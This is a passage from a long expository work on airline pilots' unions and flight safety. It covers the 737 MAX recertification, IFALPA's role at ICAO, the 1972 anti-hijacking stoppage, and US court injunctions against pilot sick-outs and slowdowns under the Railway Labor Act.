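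The FAA did require simulator training, as ALPA and others had asked, but through a separate process. The agency made only minor changes to its proposal and cleared the MAX to fly on November 18, 2020. That day, ALPA (2020) called the engineering fixes "sound".

The FAA's answers on the checklist and the wheel were convincing. Its answer on the stick shaker was weaker, because a false warning can shake the column for the rest of a flight while the crew tries to work out what has failed. In January 2021, Canadian and European regulators decided to let pilots disable the stick shaker.

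### Cockpit alerts on later models

Both crews had faced several warnings at once, some of them false. Current US rules require warning and caution alerts to reach pilots through at least two senses and require designers to limit the effects of false alarms. The FAA had excused the MAX from parts of these rules because it was a modified version of an older aircraft. The union representing the FAA's engineers objected to extending that exception to the cockpit changes in the MCAS fix. The FAA replied that the alerting system was much the same as on the previous 737, which had a good safety record.

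In December 2020 Congress gave manufacturers two years to win approval for any remaining designs with older alerting systems. Boeing was going to miss the deadline for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 and sought an extension. In late 2022 the Allied Pilots Association opposed the extension, arguing that modern alerts would reduce confusion when several systems failed together. Boeing argued that pilots who moved between versions of the MAX would be safer with the same alerts in each. This was a serious point, but Boeing could use the same argument to keep an outdated cockpit in production for as long as it sells 737s.

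Congress lifted the deadline that December but attached conditions. Boeing had to add a third, calculated source of angle-of-attack data and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings, and both also had to go into MAXs already in service. The union did not get modern alerting, but pilots will get something close to the third source and the stick shaker cutoff that the FAA had refused in 2020.

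### The Southwest pilots' lawsuit

Before the MAX entered service, Southwest's pilots were already in a dispute with the airline over whether their contract covered it. A 2006 agreement listed the aircraft they would fly. Southwest bought 150 MAXs and thought the list included them, but the pilots' union, SWAPA, disagreed and sued the airline in 2016. *Brief in Opposition* (SWAPA, 2026) alleges that Boeing then intervened in the negotiations, telling union leaders that the MAX was safe, flew like the earlier 737 and required only computer-based training, without mentioning MCAS. Later in 2016, the union agreed to a contract that included the MAX and dropped its case.

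In October 2019 SWAPA sued Boeing in Dallas for misrepresentation and for interfering in the union's dealings with Southwest. SWAPA wants compensation for the pay its members lost during the grounding, and for its own lost dues and legal fees. Boeing argued that the Railway Labor Act blocked the suit because a court would have to interpret the pilots' contracts. It also argued that the union could not sue for its members, so 8,794 pilots assigned their claims to SWAPA.

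The Texas Supreme Court ruled for the union on June 20, 2025, in an opinion reprinted in Boeing's *Appendix* (2025). All the justices agreed that the Railway Labor Act did not block the claims (Casady, 2025, *SCOTX Sides With Southwest Pilots Union in Boeing Suit*), though two dissented from another part of the ruling. The majority also held that the assignments were valid. On February 23, 2026, the US Supreme Court declined to hear Boeing's appeal, according to Law360's *The Boeing Company, Petitioner v. Southwest Airline Pilots Association*.

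These rulings let the suit go ahead in the Dallas trial court but do not settle whether Boeing misled anyone. To recover on a pilot's assigned claim, SWAPA must prove that the pilot relied on Boeing's statements and how much the pilot lost as a result. That could take a lot of work for thousands of pilots. If SWAPA's account is true, the union dealt directly with Boeing and could withhold its agreement, yet did not learn about MCAS. To find out, it would have had to know enough to ask what new software could move the stabilizer.

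### What access would have changed

The reporting programs that unions help run were unlikely to uncover the MCAS flaw before the first crash, because pilots report problems they encounter and MCAS stayed inactive on nearly every flight. One clear warning came the day before the Lion Air crash, when MCAS repeatedly pushed down the nose of the same aircraft. A different crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, cut off the electric trim and landed safely. Their maintenance entry left out important details, and the next crew took off on the fatal flight within hours.

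A union seat in the FAA group that set the training might have helped, since a working airline pilot would have had good reason to ask what happened when a sensor failed. But a pilot given the same misleading description that Boeing gave the FAA might well have accepted it too. A union engineer would have needed to see the safety assessment itself, including Boeing's assumptions about how quickly crews would react.

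The government still treats such documents as secret. When the Ethiopian victims' families asked for the MCAS safety assessment in 2020, the FAA said the law barred it from releasing Boeing's proprietary data. It also feared that manufacturers would share less if they expected publication. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but Congress could authorize a few union engineers to review the documents under a confidentiality agreement and send objections to the FAA.

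After the Lion Air crash, the FAA's estimate of 15 crashes would have been the most useful document for the unions. They could have used it to demand simulator training or a grounding while Boeing finished the software. More information would have made it easier to call for a grounding, but by March 2019 the unions already knew enough to do so. They knew about MCAS, the late fix and a second crash, and each captain had the authority to refuse to fly the aircraft.

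## International pilot federations and global standards

Airline pilots often fly aircraft that another country has certified and land at airports that other governments oversee. When the FAA was deciding how to fix the 737 MAX, for example, the British pilots' union had to send its objections to a foreign regulator. Many of the common rules come from ICAO, where only states vote, so a union that persuades its own government has won over one of 193 members.

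Thirteen pilots' associations, including ALPA and its Canadian counterpart, founded the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) in London in April 1948, when ICAO was new and still writing the rules for international flying. ALPA's founder, David Behncke, was the first president, according to IFALPA's *The Global Voice of Pilots, Since 1948*. In November 2012 the federation opened a new headquarters in Montreal, close to ICAO's.

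IFALPA represents more than 160,000 pilots in over 70 countries, according to ALPA's *Multiplying Engagement* (2026). ALPA is the largest member, with about half of those pilots, and six of IFALPA's 22 presidents have been American. ALPA's large role gives the federation access to ALPA's engineers and trained volunteers, but also makes it less representative of the world's pilots than its name suggests.

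### How ICAO makes a standard

ICAO has more than 12,000 standards and recommended practices, in 19 annexes to its founding treaty, the Chicago Convention. A new one usually takes about two years, ICAO estimates, and goes through five stages:

1. **Proposal.** An idea may come from an accident investigation, among other sources. ICAO's staff, its Air Navigation Commission and its Council review the idea before adding it to the work program.
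2. **Drafting.** A panel of specialists from states and international organizations writes the text. IFALPA can put forward pilots for these panels.
3. **Technical review.** The draft goes to the Air Navigation Commission. States nominate its 19 members and the Council appoints them, but they are supposed to act independently, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*. IFALPA has a permanent observer there, who can speak but not vote.
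4. **Consultation.** ICAO sends the draft to its member states and to organizations such as IFALPA. The federation can reply in writing, and its member unions can urge their own governments to do the same. The Commission then considers the replies and settles its final recommendation.
5. **Adoption.** The Council, which consists of 36 states, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote. IFALPA is an observer here too, and again has no vote. The standard takes effect unless a majority of ICAO's members object.

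*Making SARPs*, by the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, explains that a state that can't or won't follow a new standard is supposed to notify ICAO of a "difference". This option makes it easier to agree on standards, because a government can let one pass without planning to apply it. It also means that after IFALPA persuades ICAO to adopt a standard, it may still have to persuade each government to apply it.

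The controllers' federation also takes part in the Commission's work, and IFATCA's *ANC Liaison* describes two examples. A federation member led the small group that drafted new procedures for correcting altitudes in very cold weather. On a different proposal, the Commission heard a warning that replacing the word "volume" with "demand" might make a definition unclear. ICAO sent the proposal to states anyway, and the federation had to repeat the concern in its written reply. The federation probably has much more influence when it helps write a draft than when it objects later.

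A US union that loses an argument with the FAA can go to court, as the UPS pilots' union did over rest rules for cargo pilots. IFALPA has no similar way to challenge an ICAO standard.

It is hard to prove that IFALPA changed the wording of any particular standard, because panels write collectively and the text keeps changing after they finish. Ron Abel, then IFALPA's acting president, said in *Who are IFALPA?* that the federation had "unparalleled credibility and access to decision makers". The access is real, but it doesn't by itself show influence. The evidence is better that IFALPA affects how ICAO follows up on existing standards, including the airport standards in Annex 14.

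### Lists of deficient airports

IFALPA collects pilots' complaints about problems such as faded runway markings and controllers' poor English, and rates the airports concerned as deficient or, in the worst cases, critically deficient. It calls its list of these airports Annex 29, which is not one of ICAO's 19 annexes.

ICAO's planning group for Asia and the Pacific tells its members to treat IFALPA's complaints as valuable information. In ICAO's *ATM and Airspace Safety Deficiencies List* (2021), the staff attached IFALPA's list and invited a regional meeting to urge states to talk to the federation about the problems. They also suggested that the meeting consider adding long-standing complaints to ICAO's official list of deficiencies once they had been validated.

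Some entries are alarming. At Kabul, which IFALPA rated critically deficient, vehicles and pedestrians strayed onto the taxiways. At Jakarta, people flew large kites, often on steel cables, in the path of landing aircraft. Phuket's runway had no safety area at either end for aircraft that overran it, although Annex 14 requires one. IFALPA suggested reviewing the airport's rating because nothing had improved. Pilots leaving Lahore couldn't reach Delhi's controllers at low altitude, and Pakistan replied that this was a matter for Delhi.

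The federation cannot close an airport, so the list works mainly by embarrassing governments. *A guide to the blacklist airports* (The Independent, October 1992) named Kabul, but also Los Angeles, San Francisco, Sydney and 22 airports in Italy. The newspaper printed no ratings, so readers could not tell how much worse Kabul was than Los Angeles. A short public list of the most dangerous airports, with the remedy for each, would probably put more pressure on governments.

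Criticism from abroad can also help a national union. In 2022, after the authorities redesigned the airspace around Mexico City, IFALPA published a bulletin suggesting that controllers had received too little training. Aviación al Día reported that the Mexican pilots' union then asked to meet the authorities about the problems.

Even a rich country can tolerate being on the list. Australia was still on it in October 2025, partly because some airports declared a lower level of fire and rescue cover than ICAO requires for the aircraft using them, according to the Australian Federation of Air Pilots' *International Federation of Airline Pilot associations*.

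### The stoppage of June 1972

IFALPA put much more pressure on governments over hijacking. Pelsser's *Hijacked Pilots Urge UN Action* reports 151 hijackings and attempts from 1968 to 1970. In July 1968, hijackers took an Israeli airliner to Algeria and held the Israelis aboard hostage. IFALPA sent a delegation and threatened to boycott all flights to Algeria. Hopkins credits the threat with freeing the hostages, though governments were also negotiating.

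Treaties against hijacking already existed, but few states had ratified them. On November 6, 1971, ALPA took United Nations delegates from more than 80 countries on a chartered Boeing 747 from New York to Montreal, with 35 crew members who had been hijacked. The delegates promised action. The following June, IFALPA called a worldwide 24-hour stoppage for the 19th.

The pilots wanted better airport security, faster ratification of the treaties, and a United Nations system for punishing states that sheltered hijackers. But IFALPA was willing to call off the stoppage if the Security Council merely agreed to discuss hijacking, according to *Air strike in N.Z. "pointless"* (1972) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. The federation probably knew that it could not get a new system of sanctions in a few days.

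In the United States, the airlines' trade association went to court on June 17, arguing that the stoppage would violate the Railway Labor Act. *Air Crimes*, by ALPA's president (O'Donnell, 1973), describes what followed. The trial court ruled that the pilots were exercising their First Amendment rights and that this was not a labor dispute. The next day, an appeals court ordered ALPA to call off the protest as far as it could, then suspended its own order until 6 p.m. Chief Justice Warren Burger reinstated the order that night and told ALPA's members to stay at work. The airlines withdrew their case some weeks later, so no higher court decided whether the stoppage was legal.

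Abroad, the stoppage grounded Air France, Lufthansa, Alitalia, KLM, Swissair and Air Canada, among others, according to JTA's *Pilots Strike Against Air Piracy; Israel's Air Traffic Suspended for a Day*. Israel's government supported its pilots. No Arab airline took part, and Cairo radio called the protest an "imperialist, Zionist maneuver". Australian pilots did not take part either. The British union withdrew its official support after the government reassured it, but many members stayed home anyway, and British European Airways lost about a third of its flights, according to the BBC's *Pilots threaten worldwide strike*.

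US pilots were badly divided. O'Donnell had said on national television, "There is no way I will order my people to go to work." Despite the court order, pilots shut down Eastern and Southern, but TWA and Delta kept flying. Some United crews walked off their planes, defying both the company and their own union council. A hijacker had killed an Eastern copilot, James Hartley, in 1970, and Eastern pilots accused Delta pilots of cowardice.

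### What the stoppage achieved

The Security Council condemned hijacking the day after the stoppage, and ICAO promised to work on a treaty with enforcement powers. O'Donnell wanted every country to stop flying to any state that harbored hijackers and to bar that state's airlines. A year after the stoppage there was still no treaty, and he blamed blocs of states that did not think denying hijackers a refuge was important enough. An ICAO conference in Rome in August and September 1973 also ended without one, which was a clear defeat for IFALPA. Many governments may have been reluctant to accept a duty to cut off air links with an ally.

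IFALPA tried again in October 1977, when its leaders called for a 48-hour strike to get a special debate in the UN General Assembly (NZPA-Reuter's *Pilots to strike as hijacking protest*). The Assembly passed a resolution against hijacking the next month. In 1978 the leaders of seven large industrial democracies agreed to halt flights to countries that refused to extradite or prosecute hijackers. That was close to what the pilots had asked for, but it was a political promise rather than a worldwide treaty.

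The pilots did better on airport security. In December 1972 the FAA ordered airlines to screen all passengers and their carry-on bags. ALPA had called for screening for years, while the airlines' trade association had opposed it over cost and inconvenience. Hopkins says effective equipment was available by 1963. Hijackings of US airliners fell sharply once screening became routine.

The stoppage may have helped, but O'Donnell himself wrote that the order came after two particularly vicious attacks late in the year. In November, three men hijacked a Southern Airways jet, threatened to crash it into the nuclear facility at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and shot the copilot in the arm. Pilots had a solution ready, and the government acted after a frightening event, as it did with ground-proximity warnings and ADS-B In.

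### The European Cockpit Association

In Europe, pilots also have to influence European Union law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts technical rules, and the European Commission adopts most of them after consulting the member states. The European Cockpit Association (ECA), a Brussels-based federation of pilots' unions, comments on EASA's drafts, offers experts to its working groups and lobbies the Commission and the European Parliament. Like IFALPA at ICAO, the ECA has no vote. But EU regulations bind airlines directly, so a change the ECA wins in one doesn't depend on each government choosing to apply it.

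The ECA lost an important fight over pilot fatigue rules in 2013. It wanted to limit night duty to 10 hours, while the proposed EU rules allowed up to 11. The Parliament's transport committee voted to reject the proposal that September, but the full Parliament did not block it in October.

The ECA also works with ALPA, including on the campaign to keep two pilots in the cockpit. The two persuaded negotiators to put a labor clause in the US-EU air transport agreement. The clause was meant to prevent new transatlantic services from undermining labor standards, and ALPA says no other US air transport agreement had one.

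The clause did not prevent the case that worried the unions most. Norwegian Air Shuttle set up an Irish subsidiary, Norwegian Air International, whose pilots were based in Thailand and employed through a Singapore firm. ALPA and the ECA argued that the arrangement let the airline avoid Norwegian labor law and raised safety concerns. Nearly 35,000 pilots and supporters joined ALPA's appeal to Congress, and some US airlines also opposed the subsidiary. The US Department of Transportation approved the flights after almost three years. The unions had a reasonable complaint about labor standards, but agency contracts are not in themselves evidence of unsafe flying.

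### What international federations cannot do

IFALPA cannot order its member associations to act. In 1969 it threatened a strike over two Israelis whom Syria was holding after a hijacking, but the national associations would have had to approve the strike, according to JTA's *Airline Pilots Threaten 24-hour Protest Strike Unless Two Israelis Are Released*. During the 1972 stoppage, the associations responded in very different ways.

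The federation also has little reach where pilots have weak unions or none. If its members come from just over 70 countries, more than 100 ICAO states have no member association. In those states, IFALPA may have to rely on visiting crews to report hazards, and no local union can press the government to fix them. Visiting crews can report a bad runway, but they are much less likely to know whether a local airline is making its pilots fly tired.

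States also ignore standards for years, even when ICAO complains. In ICAO's 2021 list of failures in Asia and the Pacific, Bhutan and Vanuatu still had not fully adopted the coordinate system that GPS uses, a problem ICAO had first recorded in 1999. Thirty-three states and territories fell short on search and rescue. China's entry on airspace classification also dated from 1999, and the United States was listed for failing to send some departure messages consistently. ICAO can publish these failures and offer help, but it cannot impose fines.

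Governments sometimes cause the danger deliberately. At its 2026 conference in Istanbul, IFALPA called for urgent action against the jamming and faking of GPS signals, which ALPA attributes largely to military and geopolitical activity. Public embarrassment is unlikely to stop an army that considers jamming necessary for its defense.

Governments with large aviation markets can put pressure on countries with poor safety oversight. The FAA can stop a country's airlines from adding flights to the United States if the country's regulator does not meet ICAO standards, and the EU bans airlines it considers unsafe. IFALPA could make its reports more effective by giving the FAA and the EU evidence of poor oversight. This would help less with airports, since a government can neglect a runway without putting its airlines' foreign routes at risk.

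## Safety in contract bargaining and the legal limits on stopping work

IFALPA's member unions, rather than IFALPA itself, bargain with airlines, and they can win contract protections for safety that no regulator requires. In the United States, a union whose negotiations stall has few lawful ways to press the airline, because the Railway Labor Act can postpone a strike for years. Some unions have responded by using safety to pressure airlines.

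### What contracts add to the law

Federal rules set minimums for rest, and a contract can improve on them with shorter working days or longer breaks between trips. This matters most to cargo pilots, whom Part 117 doesn't cover. Unions can also bargain over the choice of hotel, since a pilot who can't sleep in the room benefits less from ten hours of rest.

A contract can also settle whether a pilot who reports fatigue loses pay or faces questions afterward, which Part 117 leaves open. At United in 2008, pilots could call off work for fatigue with no questions asked, according to *United Air Lines, Inc. v. Air Line Pilots Association, International*, a 2009 appeals court opinion by Rovner. At US Airways, a scheduler offered to let one pilot decline a flight because of fatigue, and he accepted. He testified that the airline then docked his pay for being unavailable, according to *US Airways,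 Inc. v. US Airline Pilots Association*, a 2011 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina.

Some clauses require the airline to release union safety volunteers from their trips, and they specify who covers the volunteers' lost pay. Others limit what managers may do with recorded flight data, because the FAA's rule on that data doesn't bind airlines.

These protections last only as long as both sides keep agreeing to them. A union can trade a rest clause for higher pay, and passengers have no vote on the deal.

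### The Horizon Air lawsuit

A dispute at Horizon Air, a regional airline owned by Alaska Air Group, shows how much a contract detail can matter. According to the pilots' union, Horizon used to let pilots who reported fatigue at their home base rest there before their next assignment. It now makes them travel as passengers to another city first (Ryan (2026), *Horizon Air Pilots Sue Over Fatigue Protections*).

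Part 117 treats that journey as duty, not rest, but doesn't clearly forbid it. The airline may want its pilots where their next flights begin. But a pilot who is already too tired to fly has to wait longer for a bed, and one who expects this may say nothing and keep flying. Ryan also cites a survey of 7,200 European pilots, in which nearly a quarter had flown despite feeling too tired or otherwise unfit. Fear of discipline and of managers' reactions discouraged them from reporting fatigue.

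The Teamsters, who represent nearly 650 Horizon pilots, sued on October 23, 2026. They say the change violates both the contract and the Railway Labor Act, and they want a court to restore the old practice (Ewing, 2026, *Teamsters Sue Horizon Air Over Pilot Rest Rules*). No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The suit came more than three and a half years into a bitter negotiation between Horizon and its pilots. Pilots picketed in Seattle and Boise in October over pay, staffing and training, and 99 percent of those who voted declared no confidence in the airline's head of operations. The union therefore had a reason to make Horizon look careless about safety, but its complaint is specific enough for an arbitrator or judge to check against the contract and past practice.

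### Withdrawing from safety programs

A union can also stop cooperating on safety by leaving an airline's confidential reporting program (ASAP), even when the law forbids it to strike.

Between 2006 and 2008, pilots' reporting programs lapsed at several airlines during labor disputes. American's lapsed when the Allied Pilots Association wanted stronger protection against discipline for pilots who reported. That protection would have limited the airline's power to act on evidence it found independently. Restarting a lapsed program requires the agreement of all three parties, so any one of them can block it. American's program eventually resumed.

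A union that thinks managers are abusing a program has a fair reason to suspend it. But suspending it also puts pressure on an airline during pay negotiations, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose matters more. During a suspension, the airline and the FAA lose warnings about hazards unrelated to the dispute. These agreements would be safer if they stayed in force while the parties argued about changes, as pilots' contracts do.

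### How long pilots must wait to strike

Under the Railway Labor Act, a pilots' contract becomes "amendable" on a set date rather than expiring, and its terms continue while the two sides negotiate new ones. Either side can open negotiations by giving 30 days' notice of the changes it wants. If they can't agree, the National Mediation Board can mediate for as long as it chooses, and it decides where and how often they meet.

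When the board concludes that mediation has failed, it must offer arbitration. If either side refuses, the board releases both from mediation, and a 30-day cooling-off period begins. If a strike would deprive part of the country of essential transportation, the president can appoint an emergency board to investigate, which usually adds another 60 days. In February 1997, President Bill Clinton appointed an emergency board minutes after American's pilots went on strike, and they returned to work. After these steps, the union may strike and the airline may impose its own terms, unless Congress intervenes.

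Pilots rarely reach that point quickly. US Airways began negotiating a joint contract for two merged groups of pilots in November 2005, and the board began mediating in January 2010. In September 2011, a judge wrote that the two sides seemed further from agreement than ever.

Until the process ends, both sides must maintain the status quo. The airline may not cut pay or change working conditions on its own. The union may not strike, and courts apply the same rule to slowdowns, mass sick calls and organized refusals of voluntary overtime. Any pilot can turn down an extra flight, but the union can't organize pilots to do so to win a better contract. If pilots start a slowdown without the union's approval, the union must make every reasonable effort to stop it.

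Another law, the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, makes it hard for federal courts to issue orders, called injunctions, against unions in labor disputes. Fiorello LaGuardia, the congressman who helped ALPA during the Century strike, sponsored it in the House. Despite this law, the Supreme Court allows an injunction when a union is violating a specific duty in the Railway Labor Act. In 2019, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, said such injunctions were permissible in rare circumstances and upheld one against a slowdown by pilots at the cargo airline Atlas Air.

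It is less clear whether these laws cover a protest that isn't aimed at an employer, and the litigation over the 1972 hijacking stoppage never settled the question.

### Major and minor disputes

The procedure for new contracts applies to major disputes, in which one side wants to create or change contract terms. Minor disputes, which are about what an existing contract means, go to compulsory arbitration, and the union may not strike over them. The names don't reflect importance. For example, a captain's firing for refusing a flight would normally be a minor dispute.

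The line between them is often uncertain. The First Circuit, another appeals court, explained that a dispute is minor if the contract or the parties' past practice "arguably" justifies what the airline did. An airline can easily meet this test. If Horizon can cite contract language that plausibly allows it to move tired pilots before they rest, the union may have to take its complaint to an arbitrator, and the new practice could continue for months in the meantime.

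In a major dispute, a court can order both sides to maintain the status quo, but only until mediation and the steps that follow it end.

### The sick-out at American

In February 1999, large numbers of American's pilots called in sick. The airline had just bought Reno Air, a smaller carrier, and the pilots objected to its plans for pay and jobs after the purchase. A federal judge ordered an end to the sick-out, but it continued, and American canceled more than 6,000 flights in all.

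The judge held the Allied Pilots Association in contempt and ordered it to pay the airline about $45 million in compensation, nearly everything the union owned. An appeals court upheld the award the following year.

The size of the award affects unions that want to protest over safety, even though the sick-out was about something else. The union had to pay because it disobeyed a court order. Once a judge has ordered an end to a slowdown, a union that misjudges what it may tell its members can risk bankruptcy.

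### United and ALPA

United's pilots had serious economic grievances. They accepted a 40 percent pay cut in 2003 while the airline was in bankruptcy, then further cuts and the loss of their pension plan. United earned about $1 billion in 2007, but the contract didn't allow either side to open new talks on its own until April 2009.

In December 2006, ALPA began pressing for earlier talks under the slogan "Fix It Now". It encouraged pilots to turn down voluntary assignments and to refuse aircraft with minor faults that the airline could legally repair later. It also told them to "fly the contract". Because of a slowdown in 2000, pilots understood this to mean following every rule so strictly that flights ran late.

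In June 2008, after fuel prices rose, United announced that it would retire about 100 aircraft and lay off 1,450 pilots. The next month, many junior pilots called in sick. United said the sick-out had forced it to cancel 329 flights in nine days, Courthouse News reported. According to JURIST's *United Airlines seeks injunction against pilot union* (2008), first officers' sick leave had reportedly risen by as much as 103 percent that summer.

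ALPA answered that people who are about to lose their jobs tend to use up their sick leave. United had expected some of this, but not so much. Sick leave rose after July 21, when the union sent pilots a letter with two sentences against misusing sick leave, followed by eight paragraphs on when a pilot could or must take it.

United sued on July 30. Two days later, ALPA agreed to tell its members clearly to stop, and the number of pilots on the sick list fell from about 475 to about 350 within days. Among Boeing 737 first officers, the share who were sick dropped from 12.2 percent in late July to 7.7 percent in the first 19 days of August. In *United Air Lines, Inc. v. Air Line Pilots Association, International*, the trial judge, Lefkow, took this as evidence that the union controlled what its members did. ALPA's lawyer objected that a union would then be punished for ending a sick-out. That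 worry is reasonable, but a message from the union would not have reduced the number of pilots who were really ill.

Lefkow granted United an injunction in November 2008, and the appeals court upheld it in March 2009. Both courts found that ALPA had done nothing meaningful to stop members from harassing colleagues who took voluntary flights. Some pilots found their names on "rat lists" at work, and others received violent horror films at home. Like pilot pushing by managers, this harassment interferes with independent judgment, because a pilot might refuse an aircraft out of fear of retaliation by colleagues.

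### US Airways and the "Safety First" campaign

US Airways and America West merged in 2005, and their pilots quarreled over how to combine their seniority lists. The pilots from the old US Airways, known as East pilots, outnumbered the West pilots from America West. In 2008 the East pilots replaced ALPA with a new union, the US Airline Pilots Association, which promised them a more favorable list.

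In late 2010 the new union commissioned a survey of the airline's safety culture. US Airways declined to take part, saying that pilots had given unprofessional and sometimes profane answers to its own recent audit. Terry von Thaden, who directed the survey, concluded that the safety culture was "generally negative and in need of intervention". East pilots made up 86 percent of the respondents.

The union then released videos on fatigue, minor faults and pressure to leave on time. It gave cooperative pilots yellow lanyards with the slogans "Safety First" and "I'm on Board". In July 2011 it took out a full-page advertisement in USA Today calling the airline unsafe, according to Cranky Flier's *US Airways Pilots Union Earns a Long Overdue Cranky Jackass Award* (2011), a blog post openly hostile to the union.

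US Airways sued that month, and the U.S. District Court for the Western District of North Carolina found that the campaign was at least partly a slowdown. The union's own messages were the most damaging evidence. A bulletin from its strike preparation committee protested unfair working conditions and told pilots to "meet or exceed" safety standards. Another bulletin, headed "Safety First," explained that the government counts a flight as on time if it arrives less than 15 minutes late. Anonymous emails told pilots to arrive at least 16 minutes late. Someone also mailed bag tags from the union's headquarters with "SAFETY FIRST!" on one side and a declaration of readiness to strike on the other.

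Judge Robert Conrad issued a preliminary injunction on September 28, 2011, and the two sides agreed to make it permanent the following January. Conrad did not have to decide whether von Thaden was right about the safety culture. US Airways may have had real safety problems, but the union made its claims about them harder to believe by combining them with a campaign for a better contract.

### What the statistics could prove

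An economist hired by US Airways, Darin Lee, compared the East pilots' behavior from May 2011 with their past behavior:

| East pilots | Earlier average | From May 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights on which pilots reported a maintenance problem | 23.6% | 33.5% in the week ending July 26 |
| Fatigue calls per month | 6.6 | 17 in May, 19 in June and 21 in the first 25 days of July |
| Days with at least one fatigue call | 17.5% | 42% |
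| Flights arriving on time | 79% | Almost 11 percentage points lower |

Lee put the odds that the rise in maintenance reports was random at about one in 800,000. This shows that something had changed, but not why, since an honest campaign to make pilots more careful could also produce such a rise.

Two comparisons are more convincing. The West pilots worked for the same company, but their performance stayed close to its historical average. They made nine fatigue calls between May and late July, fewer than usual. Maintenance reports by East pilots also rose most at airports where a report was more likely to delay or cancel the flight because US Airways had no mechanics of its own there. Pilots who cared only about safety would have had little reason to find more faults at those airports.

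Conrad did not accept all of US Airways' figures. The airline said that the pilots who test other pilots had cut their voluntary flying from 7.5 flights a month to 2.3, but he rejected this as statistically unreliable, partly because the airline hadn't shown whether it was still asking them to fly as often.

He should have been more cautious about the fatigue figures. Even in July, the several thousand East pilots together made fewer than one fatigue call a day. The earlier average may have been too low, because if some pilots had been flying tired, a good fatigue campaign would have increased the number of calls. But the union weakened this defense in its own video by promising that "substandard" hotels, a subject of the contract talks, would disappear if enough pilots refused to fly tired.

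Lefkow had been more careful with similar evidence at United. She did not count the increase in fatigue calls there as part of the job action, because she found it impossible to tell how much of it came from the union's improper efforts. ALPA's fatigue campaign looked suspicious, since the committee responsible for labor actions had devised it to help junior pilots who were facing layoffs. But United was also teaching pilots about fatigue in a new safety course, which about 2,700 had attended by September 2008, and the FAA had held a symposium on fatigue in June.

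In both cases, the judges relied on more than statistics. Rovner wrote that statistics alone cannot provide the "clear proof" needed to hold a union responsible for its members' actions. An airline can supply that proof by adding evidence of coded messages, and courts have recognized "work safe" and "check every item on the checklists" as examples. Both phrases are also good advice, so judges have to consider who sent the message, what else it contained and how pilots had responded to similar words before.

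### What one pilot may do

A captain may refuse an aircraft that is legal to fly. For example, if the weather radar is broken and storms lie along the route, the captain can decline to go even though the airline may legally postpone the repair. Another captain might accept the same aircraft on a clear day. But if a hundred captains agree to reject every aircraft with a postponed repair until they get a raise, they are taking a job action.

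Managers may still penalize a pilot for using the right to refuse. One US Airways captain testified that the airline took her off flying for 20 days after she refused an aircraft that was legal to fly but that she thought unsafe. A pilot treated this way can file a grievance under the contract with the union's help.

Another remedy is the federal aviation whistleblower law that Congress passed in 2000, 49 USC 42121. It forbids airlines and their contractors to retaliate against employees who report suspected violations of federal air safety rules to their employer or the government. The employee must complain to the Labor Department within 90 days and show that the report contributed to the punishment. The airline can win if it has clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. An employee who wins can get the job back, along with back pay and compensation.

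Karlene Petitt, the Delta first officer whom managers sent for a psychiatric evaluation, brought her case under this law. The judge ruled about four years after her safety report, a long time for someone whose career is in doubt. In December 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes, Congress extended the law's protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers.

The law mainly protects people who provide information, so a pilot who refuses a flight is in a stronger position after telling the airline which rule the flight would break. A captain may be able to decline an aircraft by saying only that it feels unsafe, but that refusal would be harder to defend in a whistleblower case.

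### Whether injunctions discourage real refusals

The US Airways union argued that the injunction would make its members work in unsafe conditions. *Pilots Can't Use Safety Concerns To Drive Labor Suit* (Gold, 2011) reports that Conrad rejected this argument in November 2011. In his original ruling, he had written that he did not intend to interfere with captains' duty to protect their passengers and aircraft, or to discourage good-faith efforts to fly safely.

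The union tried again in 2014, after US Airways merged with American, and complained that the injunction was burdensome and too broad. Conrad (2014), in *US Airways, Inc. v. US Airline Pilots Association*, answered that the injunction prohibited only what was already illegal. He acknowledged that the union had complied for two years, but kept the injunction because another round of bargaining was coming and slowdowns might resume.

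The judges were right to intervene. If unions could lawfully slow an airline down by describing the slowdown as a safety measure, the limits on strikes would have little effect, and managers would have more reason to suspect every fatigue call. The US Airways slowdown also harmed passengers, with cancellations alone affecting an estimated 1,173 a day.

But these orders can still make an honest pilot hesitate. Conrad's order required the union to tell pilots to end any concerted refusal of normal work, and its examples included "calling in fatigued" and refusing an aircraft that met the requirements for flight. A tired pilot might overlook the word "concerted" and remember only that a judge had said something about fatigue calls. Conrad's reassurance about good-faith decisions was in his reasoning, not in the numbered orders. He also barred the union from sending anything with the notice that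 pilots could reasonably read as encouragement to continue the refusals, so the union had reason to be nervous about reminding them of their right to refuse.

Barnes & Thornburg's *Judge blocks pilot slowdown at Spirit Airlines* shows similar language in a 2017 order against a slowdown at the airline. ALPA had denied any job action but promised to comply fully.

There is little direct evidence of how many pilots have flown tired or accepted a doubtful aircraft because of an injunction. Judges could reduce the danger by writing the exception for good-faith safety decisions into the order and requiring the union and the airline to jointly send it to every pilot. They could also have the airline report the number of fatigue calls to the court each month. If the number fell well below its level before the dispute, the judge would have reason to suspect that pilots had become afraid to make them.

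## When safety arguments match pilots' economic interests

Judges could recognize the US Airways slowdown because the pilots suddenly changed how they worked during a contract dispute. A union's advice about a rule is harder to judge. Pilots' unions have argued for larger crews, shorter hours and more experienced copilots. These would make flying safer if the unions are right, but would also create jobs for pilots or make pilots scarcer and better paid. A critic can fairly suspect that the unions decide what suits their members and then look for a safety reason.

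A position can help pilots and still be correct, and the airlines and manufacturers opposing them have money at stake too. It makes more sense to judge each position separately, by asking whether evidence from people without a stake supports it, whether the union has held it even when doing so went against its members' interests, and whether any change in the union's view followed a change in the evidence or in those interests.

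### The third crew member

At federal hearings in October 1947, ALPA and the flight engineers argued that crews needed a third member to cope with heavier air traffic and complex four-engine aircraft. The next year, a federal rule required a flight engineer on all transport aircraft certified for takeoff weights above 80,000 pounds. Pilots and flight engineers then fought over who should have the job, and in 1961 the National Mediation Board sided with the pilots in a dispute at one airline.

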